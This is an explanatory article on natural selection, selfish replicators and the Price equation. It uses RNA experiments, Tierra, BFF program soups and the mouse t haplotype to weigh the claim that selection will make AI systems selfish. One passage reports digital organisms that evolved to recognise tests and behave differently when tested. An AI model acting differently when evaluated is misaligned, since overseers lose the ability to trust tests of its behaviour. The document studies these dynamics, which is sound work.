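# Natural selection, selfish replicators and the goals of AI

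## What natural selection requires and what "selfish" means

Natural selection is the process by which some kinds of things become more common than others because they leave more copies or offspring. Charles Darwin set it out in 1859 to explain how plants and animals come to suit their surroundings. It does not require living matter, and within a few years writers applied it to machines. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler predicted a time when machines would hold "the real supremacy over the world", as the philosophers Boudry and Friederich recount in *The Selfish Machine*.

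An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights, which anyone who has the file can copy. Companies run many copies of the models that do well, build new models from old ones and retire the ones that do badly. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, infers that AI systems will probably come to behave selfishly, because the selfish ones will spread. Boudry and Friederich reply that people select the models, as breeders select dogs, and that this kind of selection need not favour selfishness. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly due to the words "selfish", "interest" and "goal", which mean something different when a biologist applies them to a gene than when anyone applies them to a person.

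### Lewontin's conditions

The geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation).
2. The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness).
3. Offspring take after their parents in what makes for that success (inheritance).

While these conditions hold, the population changes. Lewontin's wording of the last condition requires fitness itself to be heritable, which is a little too strict. Suppose height runs in families, and tall people have more children than short people in one generation, but height has no effect on the number of children people have in the next. The population still grows taller. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, uses this case to argue that the feature has to be heritable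 but fitness does not.

Natural selection has few requirements, and they leave out much that people associate with Darwin. Lewontin points out that any mechanism of inheritance will do, including cultural inheritance. Scarcity isn't required either. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster than the other. Godfrey-Smith adds that variation need not be random, so a program that engineers alter on purpose can still be subject to selection, though selection then explains less of the result. He also sees no theoretical distinction in biology between natural and artificial selection. A breeder's or software company's decision about which individuals to multiply is one of the causes of differences in fitness.

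Fitness here means the expected number of copies that something leaves, counting only copies that can go on to leave copies of their own. Calling something fit in this sense is not praise. Even a small difference in fitness can be enough for one type to almost completely replace another. Suppose one type of program leaves 1.1 copies per generation on average, its rival leaves 1.0, and the first type starts as 1% of the population. The ratio of the first type to its rival begins at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. The first type makes up only 2.6% of the population after 10 generations, but 54% after 50. After 100 generations, the ratio has grown by a factor of $1.1^{100} \approx 13{,}800$ to about 139 to 1, so the first type makes up a little over 99% of the population.

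That calculation does not depend on what goals, if any, the programs have. It is the same whether the faster type is a computer worm that someone wrote to spread or a pocket calculator that people like slightly better than the other one.

### Replicators and carriers

The biologist Richard Dawkins supplied most of the vocabulary, beginning with *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He defined a replicator as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", and called a replicator active if its features influence how likely it is to be copied. Selection can only work on active replicators, so "replicator" alone usually means an active one. Genes are the standard example. Dawkins proposed that tunes, ideas and other things people imitate are replicators too, and named them memes.

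Replicators mostly interact with the world indirectly. A gene that makes a deer quicker to run from wolves leaves more copies because the deer survives. Dawkins called the deer a vehicle, and biologists call an organism that carries a parasite a host. "Carrier" covers both, along with the people and machines through which a program acts and spreads. If a model's weights are the replicator, their carriers include the computers that run the model and arguably the company that decides to run it on more of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), Dawkins came to think that carriers matter much less to the theory than replicators do, and that a replicator's effects can extend well beyond any one body, since a spider's web is as much an effect of its genes as its legs are.

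The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Dawkins's word "selfish" refers to the competition between alleles, the alternative versions of a gene that can occupy the same place on a chromosome. Each place holds one allele, so if one becomes more common, the others must become less common. Alleles therefore cannot help one another in the way that genes at different places can. More generally, a selfish replicator is one whose features raise its own fitness, whatever their effect on others.

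Selfish replicators can have very pleasant effects on others. A gene for docility in dogs is a selfish replicator because it spreads when people breed from docile dogs. Boudry and Friederich grant that AI systems that people select would also be selfish in this innocuous sense, but deny that this implies anything about the character of an individual system.

Some philosophers think Dawkins's language did harm. Godfrey-Smith (2000), in *The Replicator in Retrospect*, objects to describing genes as programming or controlling the organism, and remarks that "replicatee" would often be the better word. A page on a photocopier determines what the copy looks like, but the machine does the copying. He also regards most talk of who "ultimately benefits" from evolution as metaphor. There are facts about which things survived and multiplied, and about what caused them to, but there is no further fact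 about whose benefit it was for. This seems right, and it matters when the replicator is software, because software can also be an agent with purposes of its own, and a metaphor about its "interests" is then easy to mistake for a description of those purposes.

### The Price equation, applied to human benefit

Fitness and benefit to people are separate quantities, and the usual way to relate them is an equation by George Price. He presented it in *Selection and Covariance* (Price, 1970) as a treatment of selection in general, with genetics as an application.

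The average of any feature can change for two reasons. Individuals with more of the feature may leave more or fewer copies than individuals with less of it, and the copies may differ from their originals.

For the symbols, let the feature be human benefit, $u$: how well a program serves the considered interests of the people it affects, which can differ from what they approve of at the moment. There are $n$ programs. Program $i$ has benefit $u_i$ and leaves $w_i$ copies, and the average benefit of those copies is $u_i + d_i$, where $d_i$ is the change due to imperfect copying. A bar, or the letter $E$, marks an average over the original $n$ programs. The next generation then contains $n\bar{w}$ programs, and their average benefit is

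$$\bar{u}' = \frac{\sum_i w_i (u_i + d_i)}{n\bar{w}} = \frac{E(wu) + E(wd)}{\bar{w}}.$$

Subtracting the old average $\bar{u}$ from both sides gives

$$\Delta\bar{u} = \frac{E(wu) - \bar{w}\,\bar{u}}{\bar{w}} + \frac{E(wd)}{\bar{w}} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,u)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{E(wd)}{\bar{w}}.$$

The last step uses only the definition of covariance, $E(wu) - \bar{w}\,\bar{u}$. The covariance is positive when the more beneficial programs tend to leave more copies and negative when they tend to leave fewer. So the first term is the effect of selection and the second is the effect of imperfect copying.

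Suppose half of 100 programs are helpful ($u = 1$) and half are unhelpful ($u = 0$), and assume for now that copying is perfect. Each helpful program leaves 2 copies and each unhelpful one leaves 3. Average fitness is 2.5, the covariance is $1 - 2.5 \times 0.5 = -0.25$, and the change in average benefit is $-0.25/2.5 = -0.1$. The helpful share therefore falls from 50% to 40%, or 100 of the 250 copies. If people instead inspect the copies and delete enough that each unhelpful program leaves only 1, average fitness drops to 1.5, the covariance becomes $+0.25$, and the helpful share rises by about 17 percentage points, to 67%.

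If fitness takes the place of $u$, the covariance becomes the variance of fitness, which is never negative. So with perfect copying, and as long as each type keeps the same fitness, average fitness cannot fall. This is a version of a theorem that the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1930. The average of $u$, however, can fall. In the example without deletion, average fitness rises from 2.5 to 2.6 in the same generation in which the helpful share falls. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives both the equation and the theorem, then shows that the guarantee about fitness does not hold without further assumptions when programs design their own successors.

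Imperfect copying can cancel the effect of selection. If the deletion continues but one in ten copies of a helpful program comes out unhelpful, the helpful share rises to 60% instead of 67%. Over further generations it levels off at 80%, where copying errors remove exactly as much as selection adds. The population then stops changing, even though variation, inheritance and differences in fitness are all still present. Godfrey-Smith discusses a similar case devised by the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which the rich have more children than the poor and wealth runs in families, but children tend to end up somewhat poorer than their parents, so average wealth does not change. Lewontin's conditions are therefore only a good rule of thumb for when to expect change.

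If helpful and unhelpful programs left equally many copies, the covariance would be zero and only copying errors would change the share of helpful programs. Such change, in an inherited feature that selection does not act on, is a form of drift, though population geneticists mostly use the word for chance fluctuations in who leaves copies. At one error in ten, a helpful share of 50% would fall to about 24% after seven generations, even with nothing selecting against helpfulness.

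The Price equation follows from definitions, so it cannot be false, and some critics consider it empty for that reason. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, reports that they compare it to a footballer who, when asked how his team will win, answers that it will score more goals than the other side. Gardner responds that a child learning football needs to hear exactly that. The equation defines selection in any domain, but prediction requires models that make assumptions about the case at hand.

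That defence is fair, but it means the dispute about AI has to be about where numbers like the 2, 3 and 1 in the example come from. The example assumed them, and the equation calculates the resulting change in human benefit but does not determine the numbers themselves. In Harris's model, people set them by deciding how much computing power each program's descendants receive, and even there a program's fitness can diverge from its usefulness to people.

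A feature can also covary with reproduction without causing it. Suppose that the helpful programs happen to be the fast ones and that people copy programs for their speed. Average helpfulness will rise, but it will stop rising once a program appears that is fast and unhelpful. Godfrey-Smith therefore adds that a feature evolves by natural selection only if differences in that feature partly cause the differences in reproduction. Whether selection will keep AI systems helpful depends largely on whether they are copied because they are helpful or because of some other feature that happens to accompany helpfulness.

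### Whether selection needs replicators

Dawkins held that natural selection requires replicators, but Lewontin's conditions do not include them. Under Lewontin's conditions, offspring must resemble their parents more than they resemble the rest of the parents' generation, though the resemblance can be weak.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of selection with little exact copying. A creature of size 0.75 has three offspring, of sizes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.95. A creature of size 1 has four, of sizes 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1. Only two of the seven offspring match their parent, but average size still rises from 0.875 to about 0.879. In Price's terms, selection raised the average by 0.018 and imperfect inheritance lowered it by 0.014. Godfrey-Smith concludes more generally that replicators are one way of making offspring resemble their parents. Life on Earth relies on them heavily,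 but evolution elsewhere might not.

The objection is right on the narrow point it makes. The encyclopedia records one possible reply, that a case like this mixes selection with something like mutation, and that replicators show what selection does when nothing else interferes. But anyone who replies this way accepts that selection can occur without replicators.

Godfrey-Smith himself keeps the term "replicator", with good reason. Faithful copying lets small advantages add up. The type with 1.1 copies per generation took over because its descendants kept the advantage for 100 generations. If they had inherited it as loosely as those creatures inherit size, most of each generation's gain would have been lost before the next. To use the term, we also have to specify what is multiplying. This is clear for a model's weights, since one file is a copy of another. It is much less clear for AI designs,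 because engineers who train a new model may borrow ideas from several older ones, including their competitors'. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens as such borrowing tangles the lines of descent. Godfrey-Smith finds a similar tangle in human culture, where things recur all the time but seldom because one identifiable original produced one identifiable copy. "Replicator" is therefore an accurate word for a program or a set of weights, but a loose one for an approach to building them.

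### Interests, favoured behaviour and aims

When people ask about the goals of something that evolved, they may have any of three things in mind.

One sense of "selfish" refers to the interest of a replicator, which is a figure of speech. Saying that a feature is in a gene's interest means that it would raise the gene's fitness, and in this sense a chain letter also has interests.

Another is the behaviour that selection favours, meaning whatever behaviour leads to more copies in a given population and setting. This is a matter of fact that depends on the setting. In the example above, selection favoured unhelpful behaviour until people began to delete copies, and helpful behaviour afterwards, although none of the programs had changed.

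The last is an aim, an outcome that an agent actually tries to bring about. People and many animals have aims, and some AI systems at least act as though they do, but genes and chain letters have none. In the ordinary sense, a selfish agent puts its own survival or copying above the interests of others when it chooses what to do.

Hendrycks explicitly uses "selfish" to describe how AI systems behave. They can act as if they intended to maximise their fitness without actually intending it, just as lions and liver flukes do. This distinction may well make no practical difference to the people affected while circumstances stay the same, but it matters when circumstances change.

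Contraception is a familiar example of how people's aims can differ from the metaphorical interest of their genes. Human desires took shape over a very long time in which sex regularly led to children. A desire for sex, attachment to a partner and tenderness towards infants were enough to produce descendants. Nobody needed a wish to spread their genes, and nobody had heard of genes until the twentieth century. When reliable contraception separated sex from having children, enormous numbers of people used it. Someone whose aim was to multiply copies of their genes would have refused it, and would seek out every opportunity to donate sperm or eggs. Very few people live like that. The metaphorical interest of human genes has not changed, but people aim at pleasure, company, a family of a certain size and many other things, even when this leaves fewer copies of their genes.

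Contraception is recent, and selection may still change how much people want children. If people inherit different degrees of this desire, those who want many children will tend to leave more descendants, and over enough generations the desire may spread. Selection can in this way shift aims back towards whatever now raises fitness. But a desire for children is still not a desire for copies of anything. Similarly, a model that people copy because it finishes their tasks might aim at finishing tasks, at approval, or at something that was merely correlated with these in training, and have no goal concerning how many copies of it exist.

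## RNA in a test tube and programs in a computer

Strands of RNA and very short computer programs have no aims, so they show what selection does without any intention. Since the 1960s, researchers have watched such replicators lose functions they no longer needed, live off one another, and get past tests meant to stop them.

### Viral RNA that stopped infecting

Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria. Its genes are carried on a strand of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, which an enzyme called replicase copies. Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, mixed the RNA with purified replicase and chemical building blocks in a test tube, without any bacteria. They wanted to know what would happen to the RNA if the only requirement was to multiply as fast as possible.

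After 20 minutes they moved less than a tenth of the mixture into a fresh tube of enzyme and building blocks. They made 74 such transfers, cutting the time between them to 15, 10, 7 and finally 5 minutes. Strands that the enzyme could copy quickly made up more of each sample, and dilution removed the slow ones.

After the fourth transfer, the tubes no longer produced RNA that could infect bacteria. By the 74th transfer, the strands had lost 83% of their length. The enzyme produced RNA 2.6 times as fast as it did from the original strands. Since each new strand was 17% as long, it produced strands about $2.6/0.17 \approx 15$ times as fast.

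The final RNA had lost all three of the genes it started with, according to the review *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*. In nature the virus needs genes for its protein coat and for part of the replicase. In the tube, the experimenters supplied the replicase and moved the RNA themselves, so these genes contributed nothing to copying, but the enzyme still took time to copy them. A strand that lost part of these genes by accident took less time to copy. In terms of the Price equation, the covariance between infectiousness and number of copies was negative. If the extra length had not slowed copying, only copying errors would have removed it, presumably much more slowly.

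There was a limit to what the strands could lose, because replicase has to recognise a strand before copying it. Mills and colleagues point out that random fragments of the viral RNA are not copied to completion. The contents of the tube also affected what selection kept. When Spiegelman's group repeated the transfers with a little ethidium bromide, a chemical that hinders copying, the RNA became more resistant to it within 25 rounds.

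The shortened RNA could no longer direct the production of viruses, but it still bound replicase very readily. Mills and colleagues suggested using such molecules to interfere with the virus. Inside an infected bacterium, they would tie up replicase, which depends on the full-length virus's genes. The same molecule that was harmless in the test tube, because there was nothing there for it to harm, would then be a parasite.

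### Tierra

In the RNA experiment the enzyme did the copying. The ecologist Thomas Ray built a system in which each replicator contains its own instructions for copying. Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, called it Tierra. It is a simulated computer with room in its memory for about 60,000 instructions, and Ray started it with a single program of 80 instructions. That program copies itself as follows:

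1. It searches for the patterns that mark its own beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
2. It requests a free block of memory of that length.
3. It calls its copy procedure, which writes the program into the new block one instruction at a time.
4. It splits off the copy, which starts to run as a separate program, and returns to step 2.

The first copy takes 839 steps. When the memory is 80% full, with about 375 programs, the simulator starts deleting programs. It generally deletes the oldest first, but it deletes programs sooner if they make errors. The simulator also flips bits at random, both in the memory and during copying.

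Parasites can arise from one flipped bit. The pattern 1100 marks the copy procedure and 1110 marks the end of the program. If the third digit of 1100 flips, the program finds an "end" where its copy procedure begins, calculates its length as 45 instructions and makes a copy of that length, which lacks the copy procedure. This short program cannot replicate on its own. But Tierra lets programs read and run one another's instructions, though not overwrite them. When the short program calls a copy procedure, the simulator searches nearby memory for the matching pattern and may find it in a full-length neighbour, whose code then copies the short program.

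Under the settings Ray studied most closely, short programs had an advantage, so these parasites multiplied. They could not take over completely because, once full-length hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying code within reach, produced errors and were deleted. The hosts then recovered, and the two populations rose and fell in cycles, like predators and prey.

Hosts also changed. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the 45-instruction parasite, and a 51-instruction parasite later got around the resistance. Other hosts, which Ray called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copy procedure, the procedure kept control of the parasite's processor and replaced the location and length stored there with those of the hyper-parasite. From then on, that processor copied the hyper-parasite.

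This drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives. Programs of 61 instructions then appeared that could copy themselves only next to similar programs, because each relied on its neighbour to pass control back to it. This let them be shorter, but it also let cheats of 27 instructions sit between two cooperating programs and capture control as it passed between them.

Ray wrote the 80-instruction ancestor, which could do nothing except copy itself, and designed the world it ran in: a language of 32 instructions, the search for matching patterns, the ban on overwriting, the allotment of processing time, the deletions and the error rates. The parasites, defences and cheats all evolved, but Ray's design choices strongly affected the results. Programs could borrow a copy procedure only because they were allowed to run each other's code. Short programs benefit when every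 program gets the same amount of processing time, but Ray could give long programs more. In one run with selection for large size, programs grew to over 23,000 instructions. So Tierra is good evidence that selection can produce unplanned ways of exploiting others, but weaker evidence about how common they are in worlds with other rules.

Ray wrote that the programs "invent their own fitness functions", meaning that no external score determined which ones got copied. He also quoted a warning by Peter Cariani, who wrote about emergence in robots, that such devices would not be useful for human purposes because their criteria might diverge from ours.

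### Why computer viruses mostly do not evolve

Computer viruses and worms copy themselves on real machines, but in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray denies that they can evolve. Almost any random change to ordinary machine code stops the program from working, so Ray designed Tierra's language to tolerate such changes. Computers also copy files almost perfectly, so a virus rarely changes unless somebody rewrites it or has programmed it to alter itself. Selection can still favour some of the resulting versions over others, but few new versions arise. A language model that copied its own weight file exactly would be in the same position, as Hintze (2026) notes in *Self-Replicating Language Models*.

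Ray nevertheless ran Tierra on a simulated computer, so its programs were only data to the real computer. His main reason was that any viruses that did evolve could be very hard to get rid of.

### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray began with a working replicator, but Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues began without one in *Computational Life* (2024). They filled a simulated "soup" with $2^{17}$ (131,072) programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. The programs' language, BFF, is a variant of Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. In each round, the computer pairs the programs at random, joins each pair into one string of 128 bytes, runs it and cuts it in half again. The code can overwrite any part of the string, including itself. Nothing scores the programs, and their number never changes. A program that happens to copy itself over its partner replaces it, leaving two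 copies of itself.

Self-copying programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. Few of them can have been there from the start, because takeovers happened within 128 rounds in only 3 of 1,000 runs. Switching off random mutation made little difference. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that the replicators arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and each other.

Two of the same researchers, working with new colleagues, have since qualified that conclusion. The 2024 experiments could detect replicators only once they had taken over, whereas Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, used a detector that tests single programs. The soup produced its first replicator after about 5 million tested programs on average. Drawing strings at random took 29 million when every byte was equally likely, but only 450,000 when about half the bytes were working instructions.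 Interaction between programs is therefore not an especially good way to find a replicator, though a replicator needs it to spread, because it copies itself by writing onto other programs.

The experimenters used no fitness score, but they did build in some things that make copying easier. BFF has loops and instructions that copy a byte from one place to another, and the set-up places a partner's memory right beside each program. Other languages gave very different results. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself into the partner, replicators took over within 1,000 rounds in nearly all runs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues never saw a replicator arise, although hand-written ones often took over when added. The shortest they managed to write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. They suspect that the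 length of the simplest replicator matters a lot but is not the only factor.

They also saw replicators arise and improve in 16-byte programs for the Z80, a real microprocessor. This limits Ray's point about brittleness, because real machine code can evolve if the programs are tiny and the environment is forgiving. The environment was forgiving here because the simulated Z80 redirected every memory access to somewhere within the paired programs.

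### What exploitation requires

Exploitation arose in Tierra and the BFF soup without any intent. A flipped bit produced a program that used its neighbour's code, and the program became common because using that code got it copied. Exploitation does need certain conditions, however.

Natural selection needs variation. If the ancestor had never changed, Tierra would have contained only 80-instruction programs. Once parasites have evolved, changes can arise without flipped bits, because the parasites' sloppy copying moves pieces of code between programs.

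These short replicators also need something to exploit. The 45-instruction parasite depends on hosts that still carry a copy procedure, and the shortened RNA depends on a supply of replicase.

Selection does not require scarcity, as Lewontin's bacteria in plentiful broth showed, but in Tierra parasites harm their hosts only because memory and processing time are limited. A parasite borrows its host's code and leaves it intact, and according to Ray it does no direct harm except as a competitor. In the BFF soup, space is so scarce that every new copy destroys another program.

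These conditions make exploitation possible, but it may still fail to spread. Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, gave random Z80 programs an instruction called STEAL, which takes energy from the partner and destroys a fifth of what it takes. Each program receives 24 units of energy per round, and every instruction it runs costs one. Suppose that copying takes 11 instructions and that a thief takes 10 units. A program's energy gain over the round is then:

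| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | 13 | 3 |
| Program steals | 21 | 11 |

Stealing brings in more energy immediately, whatever the partner does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and in standard models with random pairing and no memory of past partners, thieves win. In the experiment, the programs evolved to copy themselves but rarely to steal, even under the same conditions.

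Jha and colleagues explain this by the energy that copying requires. Theft drains the energy a pair needs to run its code, so heavy thieves tend to run out before they finish a copy. Programs that do not steal build up reserves from round to round. These reserves make a program run faster relative to its partner, so it can overwrite a thief before the thief finishes. In a separate test without mutation, thieves remained a minority and did much worse when they took 32 units at a time than when they took 16.

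The paper uses "cooperation" to mean only not stealing, and Jha and colleagues acknowledge that these programs still reproduce by overwriting others. The result depends on theft being wasteful, and they left out the case in which a thief keeps everything it takes. Still, they show that exploitation does not necessarily spread just because it brings an immediate gain, since the exploiter may use up something that its own copying depends on.

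### Selection for solving problems

Selection can also preserve an ability that has nothing to do with copying, if experimenters make copying depend on it. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) tested whether random 32-byte programs could evaluate a polynomial. A program that gave the right answer for three inputs was always chosen to interact with another program, while one that failed had a 30% chance of being chosen. A program that passed still had to copy itself, but it had more opportunities to do so.

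Programs evolved that could both copy themselves and solve polynomials, but problem-solving declined at first. The earliest successful replicators needed all 32 bytes for copying, and they displaced programs that solved polynomials. Later replicators used a more compact method that left most of the program free, and the number of solved polynomials rose again. The reward was also not enough for hard problems. Populations that worked on a single complex polynomial in isolation consistently failed, while those that occasionally exchanged programs with populations working on easier polynomials succeeded.

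Experimenters who select by testing may get programs that behave differently during the test. Lehman and colleagues describe an example in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). The computer scientist Charles Ofria tested mutants and tried to delete every one that copied itself faster than its parent, but his digital organisms evolved to recognise the test's unchanging inputs and stop copying themselves there, so the faster ones survived. Cicala and colleagues saw a milder version when they penalised programs for taking many steps in the polynomial test. Programs evolved that could tell the test from an encounter with another program and ran a shorter routine when tested. The test still served its purpose, because the programs had to get the polynomial right.

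## When a replicator's interests match its carrier's

The parasites in Tierra multiplied by crowding out their hosts, but most genes in a mouse can only multiply if the mouse has offspring. How far a replicator's interests match its carrier's depends on where its copies go. Suppose a carrier has $k$ offspring, each of them inherits the replicator with probability $s$, and $h$ further copies reach unrelated carriers. The replicator's fitness is then

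$$w = ks + h.$$

If $s$ never changes and $h$ is zero, the replicator's fitness is proportional to $k$, so anything that reduces the carrier's number of offspring also reduces the replicator's number of copies. A replicator can still benefit while harming its carrier if it can raise $s$ or $h$. The mouse t haplotype, a variant stretch of chromosome, raises $s$, and many viruses raise $h$.

### The mouse t haplotype

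Mice carry their chromosomes in pairs and normally pass on either member of a pair with equal probability, so $s$ is one half for most genes. The t haplotype, a variant of about a third of chromosome 17, is an exception in males. A male with one t and one ordinary chromosome passes t to between 90% and 100% of his offspring, according to *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*. Females with one copy pass it to half of theirs.

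*Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element* (Manser, Lindholm and colleagues, 2011) describes the mechanism as a poison with an antidote. A carrier male makes equal numbers of sperm with and without t, but genes in t impair the tails of the sperm that lack it. The sperm with t also have the antidote, so they can still swim. Four inverted segments stop t from swapping pieces with the ordinary chromosome, which keeps the poison and the antidote together but also keeps harmful mutations in. Many versions of t now include a mutation that kills any embryo with two copies of it.

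Bruck (1957), in *Male Segregation Ratio Advantage as a Factor in Maintaining Lethal Alleles*, worked out how common such a chromosome should become in a large population that mates at random. Let $x$ be the share of adults that carry t. Each of them has just one copy, because embryos with two die. Let $m$ be the rate at which carrier males pass it on. Then a fraction $x/2$ of eggs and $mx$ of sperm contain t, and the embryos fall into these groups:

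- two copies of t: $\frac{x}{2} \cdot mx = \frac{mx^2}{2}$, all of which die
- one copy: $\frac{x}{2}(1-mx) + \left(1-\frac{x}{2}\right)mx = x\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + m - mx\right)$
- no copies: the rest

The share of carriers among the survivors, who become the next generation of adults, is

$$x' = \frac{x\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + m - mx\right)}{1 - \tfrac{1}{2}mx^2}.$$

The population stops changing when $x' = x$. Dividing both sides by $x$ and rearranging gives $(1-x)^2 = (1-m)/m$, so

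$$x = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1-m}{m}}.$$

With fair inheritance, $m = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $x = 0$, so the lethal chromosome disappears. At $m = 0.95$, 77% of adults carry it and about 28% of embryos die ($mx^2/2$). At $m = 0.9$, 67% of adults carry it and 20% of embryos die.

The two terms of the Price equation cancel at this point. When $m = 0.95$, t makes up 39% of the adults' copies of this stretch of chromosome. Biased transmission raises that to 56% among embryos, and embryo deaths bring it back down to 39%. More than a quarter of the embryos die in every generation, with no benefit to the mice.

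In the wild, t is much rarer than this. Carroll, Meagher and colleagues (2004), in *Fitness Effects of a Selfish Gene (the Mus t Complex)*, report that surveys typically find it in 6% to 25% of mice. In one survey of 3,263 mice from 63 populations, only 6.2% carried it. So something besides the embryo deaths must be keeping t rare.

Manser, König and Lindholm (2020), in *Polyandry blocks gene drive in a wild house mouse population*, found much of the answer in a free-living population in Switzerland. Over four and a half years, 11.8% of 3,126 newborn mice carried t, compared with a predicted 66%. Paternity tests showed that 47% of 682 litters had more than one father. Some females mate with several males but have pups by only one, so the researchers estimated the true rate of multiple mating at about 61%. Multiple mating hurts male carriers because t disables half of their sperm. When a carrier's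 sperm compete with those of an ordinary male, he fathers only about 11% of the pups.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters while t is rare. Suppose a fraction $\psi$ of females mate with two males and the rest with one. Females who mate twice provide twice as many matings, so in place of one whole litter a male gets a share in two. An ordinary male fathers half of each, which adds up to one litter, and any given chromosome of his reaches half a litter's worth of pups either way. A carrier without competition passes t to 0.9 of a litter. With competition he fathers 11% of two litters and passes t to 90% of those pups, or 0.20 of a litter. So t breaks even when

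$$0.9(1-\psi) + 0.20\,\psi = 0.5,$$

which gives $\psi \approx 57\%$. The full model of Manser and colleagues gives 58%. Their estimate of 61% is just above that, so the model predicts that t will eventually die out there, and it did become rarer. The margins of error of the two percentages overlap, however, so the prediction of extinction is less secure than the decline.

t raises $s$ in a way that lowers $k$ wherever sperm from different males compete. Sperm competition probably isn't the whole explanation for t's rarity, because in some other natural populations as few as 4% of litters had several fathers. Carroll and colleagues kept wild-descended mice in ten large enclosures and found that carrier males were worse at holding territories. After one generation, t was 34% rarer than even fair inheritance would predict. Embryo deaths cannot account for this shortfall, because the version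 of t in these mice makes males with two copies sterile and does not kill embryos.

A selfish replicator can also change its carrier's behaviour. Manser and colleagues mention evidence that mice carrying t are more likely than other mice to leave the Swiss population. *Selfish migrants* models why selection on t might favour this. Multiple mating is more common in crowded places, so t may do better if its carriers move somewhere less crowded.

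### Fair inheritance and suppressor genes

Genes like t are the exception. *Ancient gene drives* explains that when inheritance is fair and genes pass only from parents to offspring, a gene gains copies by making the organism more successful. Thousands of genes in a mouse are then under selection for nearly the same thing, which is why it makes sense to speak of what is good for the mouse.

But fair inheritance needs an explanation too, because genes that break the rule can spread at enormous cost. Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, model a gene that reaches a fraction $(1+d)/2$ of offspring where fair inheritance would give it half, and that costs its carrier a fraction $q$ of those offspring. It spreads from rarity if

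$$q < d(1-q).$$

A gene that reaches 95% of offspring has $d = 0.9$, and the condition becomes $q < 0.47$. Such a gene can spread even if it destroys almost half of its carrier's offspring.

The main obstacle to a cheating gene is the rest of the genome. A gene on a different chromosome is equally likely to end up in an offspring with or without the cheating gene, so it gains nothing from the cheating but bears its share of the lost offspring. If a mutation there stops the cheating, selection favours the mutation, provided that it does less harm than it prevents. The biologist Egbert Leigh called this the "parliament of genes", because the genes that lose from any one act of cheating far outnumber those that gain. Genes close to the cheating gene on the same chromosome can also gain from it. *Mendel's First Law* recounts a proof by the theorist Ilan Eshel that selection can favour nearby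 genes that distort inheritance further, but favours genes on other chromosomes that make it fairer.

In Scott and West's model, a suppressor that reduces offspring by 1% spreads against a cheat that reduces them by 40%, but not against one that reduces them by half a percent. So only cheats that do little damage escape suppression. But selection among cheats tends to make them stronger, because stronger cheats get more copies. Eventually they do enough damage for a suppressor to spread, and it spreads faster the stronger they are.

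Fruit flies fit this picture. They have a selfish chromosome called Segregation Distorter that kills rival sperm, and Chang, Handler and colleagues (2025), in *Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, found that suppressors were widespread among 90 strains from a natural population. The t haplotype in house mice is a poor fit. It has probably been in the species for well over a million years, but Manser and colleagues report that its suppressors are rare in the wild, and Ardlie and Silver (1996), in *Low Frequency of Mouse T Haplotypes in Wild Populations*, also conclude that suppressors do not explain why t is uncommon. Scott and West concentrate on genes that gain by distorting some trait of the organism and treat sperm killers separately, so the mouse evidence does not refute them. It does show that a suppressor may not appear even when it would be useful,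 because mutation has to produce it first.

### Viruses that spread by inheritance or infection

Every copy of t comes from a parent, so inheritance alone does not align a replicator's interests with its carrier's. The replicator also has to be unable to increase its share. Many viruses can spread both from parent to offspring (vertical transmission) and between unrelated hosts (horizontal transmission), which makes it possible to vary the other part of the formula, $h$.

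Bull, Molineux and Rice (1991) tested how a virus's route of transmission affects the harm it does, using a thread-shaped virus that infects the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Such viruses do not kill their host. An infected cell keeps dividing, usually more slowly, while it releases new virus particles, and its daughter cells inherit the infection. Mild viruses outcompeted harmful ones when they could multiply only if their host did (vertical transmission), and the reverse happened when they had ample opportunity to infect new cells (horizontal transmission). According to National Geographic's *From Enemies to Friends*, a few dozen generations of vertical transmission were enough to make the viruses in Bull's experiments much milder.

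Suppose, for illustration, that a cell with a mild virus divides ten times a day and a cell with a harsh virus divides nine times. After a day, one cell with the mild virus has become 1,024 cells, and one with the harsh virus has become 512. If the experimenters transfer only cells, the harsh virus halves in number relative to the mild one every day and soon vanishes. Suppose instead that they discard the cells and add the free virus particles to fresh bacteria. If each cell with the harsh virus releases three times as many particles as a cell with the mild one, the harsh virus leads by 1,536 to 1,024, although only the route to the next host has changed.

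Messenger, Molineux and Bull (1999), in *Virulence evolution in a virus obeys a trade-off*, ran a less extreme version of this experiment with a virus called f1. All the viruses alternated between vertical and horizontal transmission, but the vertical periods were eight times longer in one treatment than in the other. The viruses that had to infect new hosts more often evolved to do more harm and produce more virus. Greater harm therefore evolved without either route being closed off entirely, though the contrast between treatments was still large.

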